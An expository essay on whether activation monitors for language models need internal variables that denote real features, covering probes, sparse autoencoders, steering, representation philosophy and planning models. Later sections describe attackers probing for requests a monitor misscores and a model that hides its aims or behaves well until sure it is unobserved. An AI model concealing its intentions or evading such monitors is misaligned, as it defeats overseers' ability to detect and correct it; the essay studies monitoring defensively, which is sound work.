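# Whether Internal Representations Must Denote Real Features to Be Useful for Monitoring

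## What internal variables, features and monitors are

Activation monitoring supervises a neural network by reading the numbers it computes internally, in addition to the text that goes in and comes out. So far it has mainly been applied to large language models, the networks behind chat assistants. Their developers want a signal that takes little compute and shows when a user is asking for help with an attack or the model itself is misbehaving. The methods come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks do by their internal workings. Researchers disagree about what an internal number has to mean before anyone should rely on an alarm built on it. Some think the number must stand for something real, such as the harmfulness of a request. Others think any number will do if it predicts trouble well enough, whatever mixture of things goes into it. Both views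 are hard to state precisely, mostly because "real" has several meanings here and people switch between them.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it computes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the activation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how each layer reads the running vector and adds its own output to it. By a late layer the vector is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs, so it should contain whatever the model has worked out about a request.

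Each entry in the list (a neuron) tends to respond to several unrelated things at once, so researchers look along directions, which are lines through the space of possible activations. To project an activation onto a direction, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products, which gives a single score. If the direction corresponds to some concept, the score measures roughly how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

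Suppose a company wants to catch harmful requests to its chat model. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built such probes for requests that seek help with cyberattacks. They ran prompts with known labels, harmful or harmless, through the model and saved the activations from a layer near the middle. They then fitted the classifier to those. The simplest version is a linear probe, which is just one list of weights w. For a request with n tokens and activations h₁ to hₙ,

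score = (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ) / n

Training adjusts w until harmful prompts score high and harmless ones low. In use, a score above a chosen threshold sets off the alarm. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds only its own computation, which is tiny compared with having a second language model read every request. Kramár and colleagues also combine the two methods by setting a low and a high threshold, using the probe's result when the score falls outside that range, and sending only the requests in between to a language model.

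A cruder method that often works too is to subtract the average activation over harmless prompts from the average over harmful ones and use the difference as the direction. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that 100 labelled examples of each kind were enough to fit a direction for harmful intent, across 12 models.

### Scoring an alarm

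Two numbers describe how good such a monitor is, and a monitor can do well on one and poorly on the other. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. TPR at 1% FPR (true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate) is the share of harmful requests the monitor catches when it also flags one in a hundred harmless requests.

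A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss most harmful requests at a low false positive rate. For example, a monitor might score three of 10 harmful requests above all 1,000 harmless ones. The other seven score below 100 of the harmless requests (perhaps homework questions about network security) and above the remaining 900. The harmful request scores higher in 3 × 1,000 + 7 × 900 = 9,300 of the 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, so the AUROC is 0.93. But a 1% false positive rate allows only ten false alarms in 1,000, so the threshold must be above all but ten of the harmless scores. The monitor then misses the seven lower-scoring harmful requests and catches only three of the ten.

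The numbers in this example are close to those from real systems. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* cites a deployed safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 and a TPR of 0.30 at 1% FPR. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which tests activation monitors for AI agents, found a smaller gap between AUROC and detection rate. On one dataset, a monitor that combined activations with outwardly observable signals reached an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of cases at a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%. A threshold can also produce more false alarms than intended, as on another dataset, where one set for 10% produced 11.4%.

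The low false-alarm region matters because harmful requests are rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, then 100,000 requests contain 100 harmful ones. The monitor in the worked example would catch 30 of those and wrongly flag 999 harmless ones, about 33 false alarms for each true one. A company can accept that ratio if a language model then reviews the flagged requests, but probably not if the next step is closing the user's account.

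### Dictionaries, superposition and steering

A probe needs labels, and therefore somebody who knows in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a long list, its dictionary. One half of the SAE turns h into a set of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero. The other half multiplies each coefficient by its direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction, ĥ. In the standard version, training minimises

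loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one, and ‖z‖₁ is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the sizes of the coefficients. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for the sake of using few directions. Nothing in the loss mentions meaning. Labels come afterwards, when people or other language models look at the inputs on which a given direction is active and write down what those inputs have in common. For the harmful-request monitor, an engineer could search the dictionary for an entry that responds to requests about malware, say, and put the alarm on its coefficient.

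The dictionary normally has more directions than the activation vector has numbers. The justification is superposition, in which a network packs more features into an activation space than the space has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two on-off properties in a single number. For example, one property could be "mentions malware" and the other "is written in French", each holding independently for one request in a hundred. The network writes 1 for malware and −1 for French. The scheme fails only when both hold, one request in 10,000, because the two cancel to 0, the same value as when neither holds. A decoder that treats the positive and negative sides separately recovers about 99% of the variation in each property. The best purely linear readout recovers half, however rare the properties are.

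A poor score from a linear probe used for monitoring is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. Neurons that respond to several properties are also weak evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular directions are rotated 45 degrees relative to the neurons, every neuron responds to both properties even though the directions don't overlap.

Steering changes a model's activations, whereas probes and SAEs only read them. During a run, the researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of some direction v, replacing the activation h with h + αv, and observes what the model does. If adding a "harmful" direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, then something in the later layers responds to that direction. How much this shows about what the direction means is disputed.

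### Three senses of "real"

Interpretability papers call nearly all of these things features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word used for single neurons, directions, entries in an SAE's dictionary and parts of circuits (the subnetworks that produce a behaviour). *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher, finds a deeper confusion in some of the field's founding papers, where "feature" sometimes means something inside the network, such as a curve detector, and sometimes something in the picture, such as the curve. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. From here on, "feature" means a candidate internal variable, usually a direction, that someone says stands for a property.

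An internal variable denotes a property if it stands for that definite property and so can be right or wrong about it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts activations as representations only if they carry information about something, the network uses that information, and they can misrepresent that thing. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) similarly holds that an internal variable matches a human concept only if it activates along with the concept and plays the concept's role in the computation. These standards are demanding, and in practice a variable can meet some of their conditions without meeting the others.

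A variable is *real in the world* if it tracks a property of the input or the environment that exists apart from the model. A request for working ransomware, for example, is harmful whether or not any network reads it. A variable is *real in the model* if the network's own computation uses it. A variable is *canonical* if an analysis recovers it regardless of random seed, size or method. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses "canonical" more strictly, for a set of units that is unique, complete and impossible to split further. The paper illustrates how uniqueness can fail with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one might describe the same activations with nine, one for each coloured shape. The sparsity penalty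 favours the larger dictionary because it can represent a blue square with one active entry instead of two.

The harmful-request monitor can have any one of these properties without the other two. For example, a probe could track harm using traces of a request's harmfulness that remain in a layer's activations from earlier processing but that no later layer uses. Barez and colleagues warn that a successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model depends on it. The probe's direction need not be canonical either. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* fitted directions at the same layer in two ways, from the activation at the last token and from the largest values across all tokens. Both directions separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but they were nearly at right angles, and removing the first left the second essentially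 intact.

A variable can affect a model's behavior without tracking harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines harmless requests that three chat models wrongly refused. At the last token of the user's words, the activations for these requests mostly resembled those for other harmless requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that the chat software adds, they resembled those for refused harmful requests. A variable at that later position correlates with refusal, and pushing activations along it tends to produce refusals, so the network does use it. But a monitor based on it would flag people making harmless requests. Its effect on refusal also doesn't make it canonical, because other structures in the same network may control refusal too, as Barez and colleagues note.

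A variable that is only canonical is easier to imagine than to find. Suppose a quirk of the network's random starting weights survived training and makes activations spread widely along one direction. Every SAE might find that direction, whatever its size or seed, even if no later layer reads it and it matches no property that anyone could describe without mentioning the network. The analyses would then agree perfectly, but the company would learn nothing about its users from that agreement.

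Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a finer scale. The lowest level requires only that some decoder do better than a baseline that ignores the activation. The next levels are, in order, accurate readout, recovery of the directions themselves, replacement of the activation without damage to behaviour, and interventions that change behaviour through the claimed pathway. The highest level is an account that predicts cases it was not fitted to. Roughly, readout bears on whether a feature is real in the world (if the property exists apart from the model), recovery of the directions on whether it is canonical, and the last two levels on whether it is real in the model. Shi and colleagues say that the levels do not form a chain of implications. For example, a feature's values can be readable while the set of directions that generated the activations remains undetermined.

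### Composite variables and the two claims

A composite variable combines several factors and denotes no single property. People keep it because it predicts or changes an outcome. A probe for harmful requests may well be one. It might respond a little to the names of hacking tools, an urgent tone, the absence of a stated employer, and the style of the prompts that happened to be in the training set. The sum of these responses predicts the label without denoting a property of requests, so the variable doesn't misrepresent a request even when the alarm is wrong.

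A variable can have parts without being composite in this sense. Leask and colleagues found an SAE entry for Einstein that breaks down into entries for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The entry still denotes Einstein, so it is wrong if it activates for somebody else. Similarly, an entry for blue squares can be broken down into "blue" and "square" and still denote something that exists.

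The network learns some composites during training, and engineers fit others. For example, training may have produced a single direction that combines apparent harm, wording and context and causes the network to refuse, whether or not anyone looks for it. A probe's weights instead come from an engineer's optimisation on labels the engineer chose, and the network need not compute w·h. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between finding out what a network's existing components do and choosing a role first, then looking for components that fit it. The method used to find a composite doesn't settle which kind it is. An engineer constructs a difference of averages, but it may match a direction that the network reads, and only an intervention such as steering can give evidence of that. The difference matters for a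 monitor because a learned composite has a causal tie to the model's behaviour, while a fitted one is tied to the outcome only through the examples used to fit it.

The dispute, then, is between two incompatible claims. The *denotation claim* says that a monitor is trustworthy only if its variables denote real features. The *prediction claim* says that a composite that predicts the outcome is enough. Barez and colleagues lean toward the prediction claim for safety filters, which are meant to detect a danger rather than explain it. The denotation claim has three versions, one for each sense of "real", and evidence for one gives little support to the others. For example, showing that an SAE entry reappears under every random seed does not yet show anything about harm.

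The prediction claim is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify the requests on which the prediction must hold. Kramár and colleagues found that probes fitted on short prompts did badly on long ones. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a monitor and the data it is used on. A defender of composites could always reply that a probe which fails on long prompts never really predicted the outcome, but that would make the claim true by definition and useless. To be worth testing, the claim has to specify in advance the requests on which the composite must keep working, including requests from people trying to evade it.

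## Arguments over whether a useful representation must denote something

Long before anyone monitored a language model's activations, philosophers and cognitive scientists disagreed about what the internal states of brains and robots stand for. They often use the example of a person running to catch a ball.

### States that direct action

On a common view in neuroscience, a brain state represents whatever is supposed to trigger it. Certain cells in the visual cortex represent edges, for example, because edges normally activate them. States like these describe the world without specifying what to do about it. Mandik (2005), in *Action-Oriented Representation*, adds that a state can also represent what it is supposed to cause. On his account, the command that swings an animal's eye to the left represents something happening on the left just as well as a sensory signal from the left does. He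 calls a representation action-oriented if its content is at least partly a command.

The philosopher Andy Clark had defined action-oriented representations more narrowly in 1997, as states that always describe a situation and direct action at once. For example, a single state in a frog might both register a fly on the left and trigger the tongue. Michael Wheeler later developed Clark's idea. *Body Language*, a book review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes Wheeler's version as temporary maps for movement that depend entirely on the action at hand.

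Mandik's main example is a creature that steers towards light with only one light sensor. The sensor measures brightness, which indicates how near the light is but not its direction. The creature can find the direction by swinging the sensor from side to side and comparing the two readings, provided it keeps track of where the sensor was pointing for each. Mandik built a Lego robot, Tanky Jr., that did this in two ways. In one version, touch sensors signalled when the light sensor had reached either end of its swing. In the other, he removed the touch sensors, and the program used a record of the commands it had sent to the motor. Both versions steered towards a spot of light equally well, and Mandik concludes that the record of commands is as much a representation as the touch signal. His simulated creatures gave weaker support. After artificial evolution, those with a copy of their own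 motor commands did not consistently outperform those with only a food sensor, which Mandik attributes to their having no memory for comparing earlier and later readings.

The robot's record still denotes something. If the motor jammed, the record would place the sensor on the left even though the sensor had never moved, and the record would be wrong. So a state can guide action and still be true or false.

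In *What is action-oriented perception?*, Drayson objects that Clark and Wheeler conflate a claim about mechanism, that the machinery of perception is closely tied to the machinery of action, with a claim about content, that perceptual states present the world in terms of possible actions. Neither claim follows from the other, and Drayson argues that the reasons offered for the first tend to undermine the reasons offered for the second. The same caution applies to the direction that Zhao and colleagues linked to refusal in chat models. Its effect on refusals is a fact about mechanism, and we need a further argument to show that it has the content "refuse", or "this request is harmful", or any content at all.

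### The fielder and the landing point

The obvious explanation of how people catch a high ball is that they work out from the start of its flight where it will land, and run there. In 1968 Chapman described a method that never uses the landing point. Let α be the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball, and ignore air resistance. At time t the ball's height is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and T is the length of the whole flight. If the fielder is standing where the ball will land, its horizontal distance from him is v(T − t), where v is its horizontal speed. Dividing the height by the distance gives

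tan α = ½gt(T − t) / (v(T − t)) = gt / (2v)

So tan α grows at a constant rate, about 0.29 per second for a ball travelling at 17 metres per second. The growth slows down if the ball is going to land in front of the fielder and speeds up if it is going to land behind him. He can therefore run forwards when it slows and backwards when it speeds up, adjusting his pace to keep the acceleration of tan α at zero. If he manages that, he and the ball arrive together. He needs no estimate of the ball's speed, its distance or where it will land.

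McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, tested whether fielders run so that the acceleration of tan α stays at zero, where α is the angle of elevation of their gaze to the ball. Six skilled players each tried to catch about 50 balls from a bowling machine 45 metres away, which landed up to about 10 metres in front of or behind them. In a sample of 42 successful catches, the acceleration differed reliably from zero in only three. Unless they had only a metre or two to cover, the players were still moving when they caught the ball, and they ran more slowly when it took a higher path and stayed up longer. McLeod and Dienes took this as a sign that the players did not know where the ball would land, since running to the landing spot and waiting there would have been safer.

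Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) later found similar evidence in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, which compared the prediction theory with Chapman's and with another strategy that relies only on how the ball appears to move. Brown University (2010) reported that the result showed prediction has little to do with catching a fly ball. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* (2013) similarly argues that neither optical strategy requires the fielder to predict anything about the ball's future location.

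Later work has made the case less clear. *No free lunch in ball catching* (Höfer, Raisch and colleagues, 2018) points out that a fielder who predicts the landing point still need not run there as fast as possible, because the ball may change course in mid-flight. Arriving just in time is therefore weak evidence against prediction. *Computational elements of natural vision*, a 2025 review, discusses a model that treats catching as planning under uncertainty and tries to explain why the simple strategies arise. If such a model is right, a fielder might appear to follow Chapman's rule because he is predicting well.

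The most direct challenge comes from Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*. At normal gravity, their predictive model and the optical strategy lead to almost the same running paths, so they made gravity 10% stronger or weaker in virtual reality. In their model, the runner keeps re-estimating where and when the ball will land, using what he sees and assumed values for gravity and ball size. Across 11 participants, stronger gravity led to more curved paths when people ran forwards. The predictive model reproduced this pattern, but the optical strategy did not, even with extra adjustable parameters. Unlike in real catching, the simulated balls met no air resistance and disappeared for the last 10% of their flight, and participants pressed a button instead of catching them.

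Chapman's rule works whether or not people use it, so a system can succeed without any variable for the thing its task is about. This gives only limited support to the prediction claim about monitors, because the fielder's variable still denotes something other than the landing point. It denotes the acceleration of tan α, a definite quantity that relates him to the ball and that poor eyesight could lead him to misjudge. The corresponding monitor would track something definite other than harm, such as whether a request includes exploit code, and would work as long as that feature and harm went together. The fielder case offers no example of a composite variable.

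In simulations of fielding by Höfer and colleagues, Chapman's rule coped better with air resistance, while predicting the landing point coped better with random noise in perception or movement. Air resistance breaks the predictive method's assumption that the ball follows a parabola, so a variable for the landing point failed even though that was the right thing to represent. A variable that works for one task also may not work for a related one. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that the optical quantity that could guide a fielder's running does not explain how he judges whether he can reach a ball. Similarly, a monitor's score might identify harmful requests but be no use for judging how serious they are.

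### Doing a job and corresponding to something

These disputes rest on two views of what makes a state a representation. On the relational view, a state represents something by corresponding to it, for example by varying reliably with it. On the functional view, a state represents something because of the job it does in the system. The metal strip in an old thermostat qualifies on both views, since it bends with the temperature and its bending switches the heating. A spare strip in a drawer qualifies only on the relational view, because it bends with the temperature but controls nothing. A timer that turns the heating on every evening does the thermostat's job all winter without tracking temperature, so it qualifies only on the functional view, and it will also heat the house on warm spring evenings.

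Probes test whether a state corresponds to something, while steering tests what it does in the model, and the results can differ. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from BERT, an older language model. A linear probe could read parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy, but removing the information that such probes exploit had little effect on how well the model predicted words. The information matched real parts of speech, but as far as this test could show, the model hardly used it.

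Proposals for language models, such as the conditions in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tend to require that a representation both correspond to something and serve a function. The further condition that a state be able to misrepresent is the hardest to apply, because a state can only be wrong relative to some standard. For brains, theories like Mandik's usually take the standard from evolution, which selected the state for some purpose. The nearest equivalent for a language model is training, which rewarded good predictions of text and later, in chat models, responses that people preferred. Suppose a direction is active on requests for malware. Training may have kept it because it tracked malware, or because it tracked the kind of text that usually comes before a refusal. If the direction is also active when someone is about to refuse to share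 a cake recipe, it is wrong only on the first account. A probe fitted to labels avoids this problem because the engineer sets the standard, but that standard reflects the engineer's purpose, and we learn little about the model from it.

Holists object more generally that no single state has content by itself, and that content belongs to the system as a whole. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made a similar argument about language. Joshi and colleagues illustrate it with an unfamiliar speaker whose word for "cold" might refer to temperature, discomfort or something metaphorical, and whose behaviour alone cannot settle which. Similarly, a direction's contribution in a language model depends on which other directions are active and on what the later layers do with them, so a label that fits on short English prompts may not fit in the middle of a long coding session.

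Holism is a good reason to treat labels as provisional, but it doesn't favour composites, because a composite's record of predicting harm also depends on the rest of the network and retraining the model could spoil it just as easily. Nor does holism rule out denotation in practice. A direction's meaning could depend on the whole network and still stay the same across every request a monitor is likely to receive, in which case the engineer loses nothing by treating the meaning as a property of the direction. Experiments are needed to test whether it does stay the same.

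### Being wrong and being unhelpful

A state that denotes something can be false, while a composite can only be unhelpful. Suppose an SAE entry denotes requests for working malware, and it is active when a novelist asks for a scene in which a character writes a virus. Anyone who reads the request can see that the entry is wrong. If a composite gives the same request a score of 0.8, nothing about the request makes that score false. People who treat a high score as a verdict of "harmful" will have made a mistake, but the mistake is in the rule they attached to the score. The score itself can be criticized only over many requests, if it too often ranks harmless ones above harmful ones.

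An engineer can check a variable that denotes a real feature one case at a time, without knowing whether any harm followed. Errors in such a variable are also easier to explain. In the experiment by Aguado and López-Moliner, when gravity was stronger than on Earth, participants judged that the ball would arrive later than it did. This would be expected if people partly assume normal gravity, so the error points to that assumption. A composite score that is too high may have no such assumption behind it, only the sum of many small correlations in the training examples.

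This advantage matters most where outcomes are unknown. If a model conceals what it is trying to do, nobody can label its past behaviour as honest or dishonest, so there are no labels to test a composite against. A direction that denotes something more basic, such as the model's treating its situation as a test, might still be checked on ordinary cases where the answer is known. But the check would only establish what the direction denotes in those cases. Applying it to a model that is concealing its aims assumes that it denotes the same thing there, which the concept of denotation does not guarantee.

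### Whether models have nameable parts

The strong feature hypothesis holds that a network stores nearly everything it computes with as directions, and that each direction stands for one thing a person could understand. If this were true, the requirement that a useful representation denote something would be easy to meet, and researchers could in principle list all the directions in a model and look for the dangerous ones. A weaker hypothesis, that many features take this form, has good experimental support. By 2024, critics in interpretability had pointed out that evidence for the weaker hypothesis is often taken to support the strong one.

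The strong version could fail in a case like the fielder's. Someone who listed every variable inside a fielder who follows Chapman's rule would find none for the landing point, and might conclude that he has no idea where to run. Training can produce such a system unintentionally. When Höfer and colleagues ran an optimisation procedure to find a direct mapping from camera input to movement, it arrived at a strategy equivalent to Chapman's, at least in two dimensions and under conditions that suit the strategy. A language model might likewise refuse requests for malware because of many small adjustments across its layers, with no single direction for harmfulness. An auditor who searched its dictionary for such a direction would not find one, and the failed search would not show whether the model tells harmful requests apart. A composite of the adjustments might then be the only thing a monitor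 could use.

Most methods for finding features analyse a layer's activations without looking at how later layers use them, and some researchers also argue that this finds features of the activations instead of features of the model. For example, suppose that ten neurons together compute the square of a number x, and the next layer reads the result along one direction in their activation space. Activity along the other directions has no effect on the next layer, but it also varies with x, and an SAE trained on these activations gets no information about which direction the next layer reads. It would probably return several directions, each active over some range of x, and none of them would represent x². They might still look meaningful to someone who inspected the inputs that activate them.

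Similarly, if two properties of requests are closely related in the training text, that relation will leave traces in the activations even if the model treats the properties as independent. A dictionary could then include an entry for the relation, which exists in the world but not in the model.

How much this matters depends on what the monitor is for. A company that wants to know what its users are asking for can use a feature of the activations that the model ignores, because the activations still contain evidence about the request. If the company wants to know what the model is trying to do, a feature the model ignores is much weaker evidence. It might still correlate with the model's aims, but because the model doesn't use it, the correlation could disappear without any change in what the model does.

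### Judging variables by results

Some interpretability researchers have responded to these doubts with a pragmatic view. As Joshi and colleagues summarize it, a researcher should choose a proxy task, one on which success would bring the ultimate goal closer, and judge methods by how well they do on it. The view is partly a reaction to years of work on SAEs, in which researchers measured progress by reconstruction error and sparsity, though nobody knew how to use better scores to make a model safer. Pragmatists also recommend trying the simplest method first. If a difference of two averages catches more harmful requests than a carefully labelled dictionary entry, they would use the difference. Some of them had expected classifiers built on interpretable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but in tests the classifiers mostly did not.

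Pragmatists can still care about what a variable denotes, since predicting a model's behaviour from a hypothesis about its internals can be a proxy task. They also recognise that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by spotting models that write in their reasoning that they are about to lie, but still miss models that lie without mentioning it. They suggest continuing to test on different data and replacing the proxy when it no longer tracks the goal.

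Other researchers who want practical results use a stricter definition of interpretability. They exclude probes used only as black-box classifiers, because nobody is relying on any understanding of what the model computes. Such a probe can still be a good monitor. They argue that when developers can observe and label bad behaviour, ordinary machine learning usually solves the problem, and knowledge of the internals adds little. Understanding becomes useful when the data or labels are inadequate.

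Suppose that every chest X-ray with pneumonia in a training set comes from hospital A and every healthy one from hospital B. A classifier could score perfectly by recognising the hospital. The harmful-request monitor faces the same risk if all its harmful examples come from one team of testers who write long, polite prompts. The prediction claim is unaffected if developers can solve this by collecting more varied examples. But suppose that a model behaves well until it is sure that nobody is testing it, so developers have no examples on which it acts differently from a well-behaved model. A composite would then have nothing to learn from. To trust an internal variable, developers would need a reason other than its record of predicting the behaviour in question, and the most obvious candidate is knowing what the variable denotes.

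### Whether the causal reply defeats the pragmatic view

Joshi and colleagues argue that the pragmatic view depends on the kind of knowledge its supporters claim to do without. A method's success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if the method has found something that matters beyond the proxy's data. Several internal explanations may account for the success, and some would fail on the real goal, so the success is informative only to the extent that the evidence rules those out. This is a requirement of identifiability, which concerns how far the available evidence determines an internal variable. They compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

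The history of the fielder problem fits this argument. Prediction and Chapman's rule both account for catching at normal gravity, so no number of successful catches on Earth could have settled which one fielders use. Changing the gravity, like bringing in the magnet, provided a way to tell them apart.

To support their argument, Joshi and colleagues cite steering vectors that lose calibration on unfamiliar data and edits to a model's knowledge that revert when someone rephrases the question. They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than their methods could establish. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary for this and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

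One piece of evidence from Joshi and colleagues doesn't help decide between the two sides. Probes built on SAE features failed under distribution shift, which they attribute to training data that did not pin down the right features. But SAE features are supposed to have meanings, so a pragmatist can cite the same failure as evidence that building a classifier on interpretable features does not make it more reliable.

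On a strict reading of the reply, a researcher must rule out every rival explanation that would pass the proxy and fail the goal. No finite set of tests can do that, so every monitor would fail this standard, including one built on denoting features. On a looser reading, the researcher must name the plausible rivals and run tests that would tell them apart. Pragmatists already accept most of this when they recommend testing on different data. Joshi and colleagues add that the researcher should state in advance which assumption the method depends on, so that people can check it before deployment and know what sort of failure to expect if it is false.

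Joshi and colleagues also suggest that different uses need different amounts of identification, and they do not claim that every task requires the true variables. Editing a piece of knowledge in a model requires individual variables, while steering may need only the right group of them. Binary classification, which is what an alarm does, needs the variables only up to an affine transformation, so it can use reversible weighted mixtures of the originals. For example, if an analysis returns the sum and the difference of "malware" and "urgent", a linear probe can recover "malware" by adding half of each. Their philosophical appendix treats identifiability as a matter of what structure the evidence can fix, and makes no claim about which entities exist. On this account a monitor can use composite variables, so the reply does not establish the denotation claim.

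Tolerating mixed variables doesn't settle which mixture a probe should use, which is a problem for the prediction claim. If harmful prompts in the training set are always long and polite, a probe that relies on harm and one that relies on style fit the data equally well. Joshi and colleagues describe the same limit in one of their own preferred methods, an SAE trained on pairs of texts that differ in some respects. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method cannot separate them. So the causal approach needs varied data as much as the pragmatic one, but it has the advantage of letting researchers identify in advance which kind of variation is missing.

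The reply therefore adds a condition to the pragmatic view but does not defeat it. How much the condition matters depends on whether people would discover a monitor's failures. Suppose a company uses a probe to flag harmful requests and has people review a sample of the traffic, including requests that the probe passed. If the probe has learned the testers' writing style, reviewers will eventually find harmful requests that it missed, and the company can retrain it. A pragmatist can reasonably say that this takes less work than working out beforehand what the probe had learned.

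If a model hides its intentions, people may not discover that a proxy is bad until its errors have done damage, and the pragmatist's remedy of replacing it then comes too late. The causal approach also has difficulty here, because ordinary data contain no variation that separates a model hiding its intentions from one with nothing to hide. The remaining option is to create that variation by changing the model's activations directly and observing how its behaviour changes. Joshi and colleagues count such interventions as evidence, but warn that a direction that controls a behaviour may still mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut the model does not normally use.

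## What theory says a monitor needs to recover

The simplest support for the prediction claim comes from decision theory, where the best possible alarm needs only one composite number for each request.

### The best alarm on familiar traffic

Suppose a company knows, for every activation h, the probability p(h) that the request behind it is harmful. A false alarm costs the company c_FA, and a missed harmful request costs it c_miss. Flagging the request then has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c_FA, and letting it through has an expected cost of p·c_miss. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p)·c_FA < p·c_miss, which rearranges to

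p(h) > c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss)

If missing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the company should flag every request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful.

If p is correct for the monitored traffic, no rule that reads the same activations has a lower average loss than deciding from p alone, even if that rule uses a complete and correctly labelled feature dictionary. Suppose a lecturer's request for exploit code and a vague question about a neighbour's wifi both have p = 0.02. The reasons for suspicion differ, but the best decision is the same for both.

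The number p combines topic, wording, tone and anything else in the activation, weighted to best predict harm. It does not correspond to any property of the request itself. A security firm and a homework site could receive identical requests and correctly assign them different probabilities of harm, because harmful requests make up different shares of their traffic.

The company doesn't need p itself, because any score that ranks requests in the same order works as well with a suitable threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding such a score also catches as many harmful requests as possible at any chosen false positive rate. The argument therefore covers companies that limit their false positive rate instead of weighing false alarms against missed harmful requests.

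All of this assumes that the traffic stays the same. If harmful requests become ten times as common but are otherwise the same, the odds of harm rise by about the same factor for every activation, so their order stays the same and the company only has to move the threshold. If attackers start writing in a different style, the order itself can be wrong. The old data give no value of p for activations that never occurred in the old traffic, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

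### Models that keep only what planning needs

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, has a more developed version of the argument. Some of these programs plan with a learned model that predicts what each action leads to. Researchers usually train the model to predict the next state as accurately as possible. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a program with limited capacity should model only what planning uses.

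A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function v gives each state a number, ideally the total reward to expect from there. Planning repeatedly applies the update

T_π[v](s) = E[ r + γ·v(S′) ]

where E is the expected value, r is the reward for the action that π chooses in state s, S′ is the next state, and γ is a factor below 1 that discounts later rewards. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if they produce the same updates for every pair.

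For example, suppose a delivery robot can reach the loading bay equally quickly from either of two corridors. A model that mixes up the two corridors is wrong about the building but gives the same updates as a correct model. If the robot later has to recharge and only the left corridor has a socket, the model's updates become wrong.

Grimm and colleagues proved that the class of equivalent models shrinks as the sets of policies and functions grow, until only the true model remains. They also worked out how fast it shrinks. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, the transition probabilities have 180 free parameters. Two independent policies and five independent value functions leave at most 100 of them undetermined, and the same two policies with ten such functions determine them all. How much of the true model must be recovered therefore depends on how many different uses the model will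 have, and a harm alarm, which has one use, needs close to the minimum.

Another result from the same paper poses a difficulty for the denotation claim. When the available models are too simple to describe the world fully, the one that best fits the observed transitions may not be value equivalent, even though another available model is. By the same reasoning, an SAE with a limited dictionary might use all its entries to reconstruct activations as well as possible and have none that separate harmful from harmless requests, while a cruder probe separates them correctly.

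MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, is the best-known system of this kind. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) gives its loss, which adds up the errors in predicting the reward, the value and the action to take at each step of an imagined future. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, no part of the loss requires MuZero's internal states to reproduce what it observes.

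A model that is useful for decisions can contain states that correspond to nothing real. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that a model that always predicts a single next state can support correct one-step decisions even when the environment is random. If an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, the model could predict a state worth 5 that never occurs.

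A learned model can become inaccurate when conditions change. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports that MuZero's model struggles to evaluate policies unlike those it trained on. MuZero's search limits the effect of these errors by favouring actions that its policy already prefers, for which the model is more accurate. A monitor lacks this protection because users choose the requests, and an attacker will look for ones it scores wrongly.

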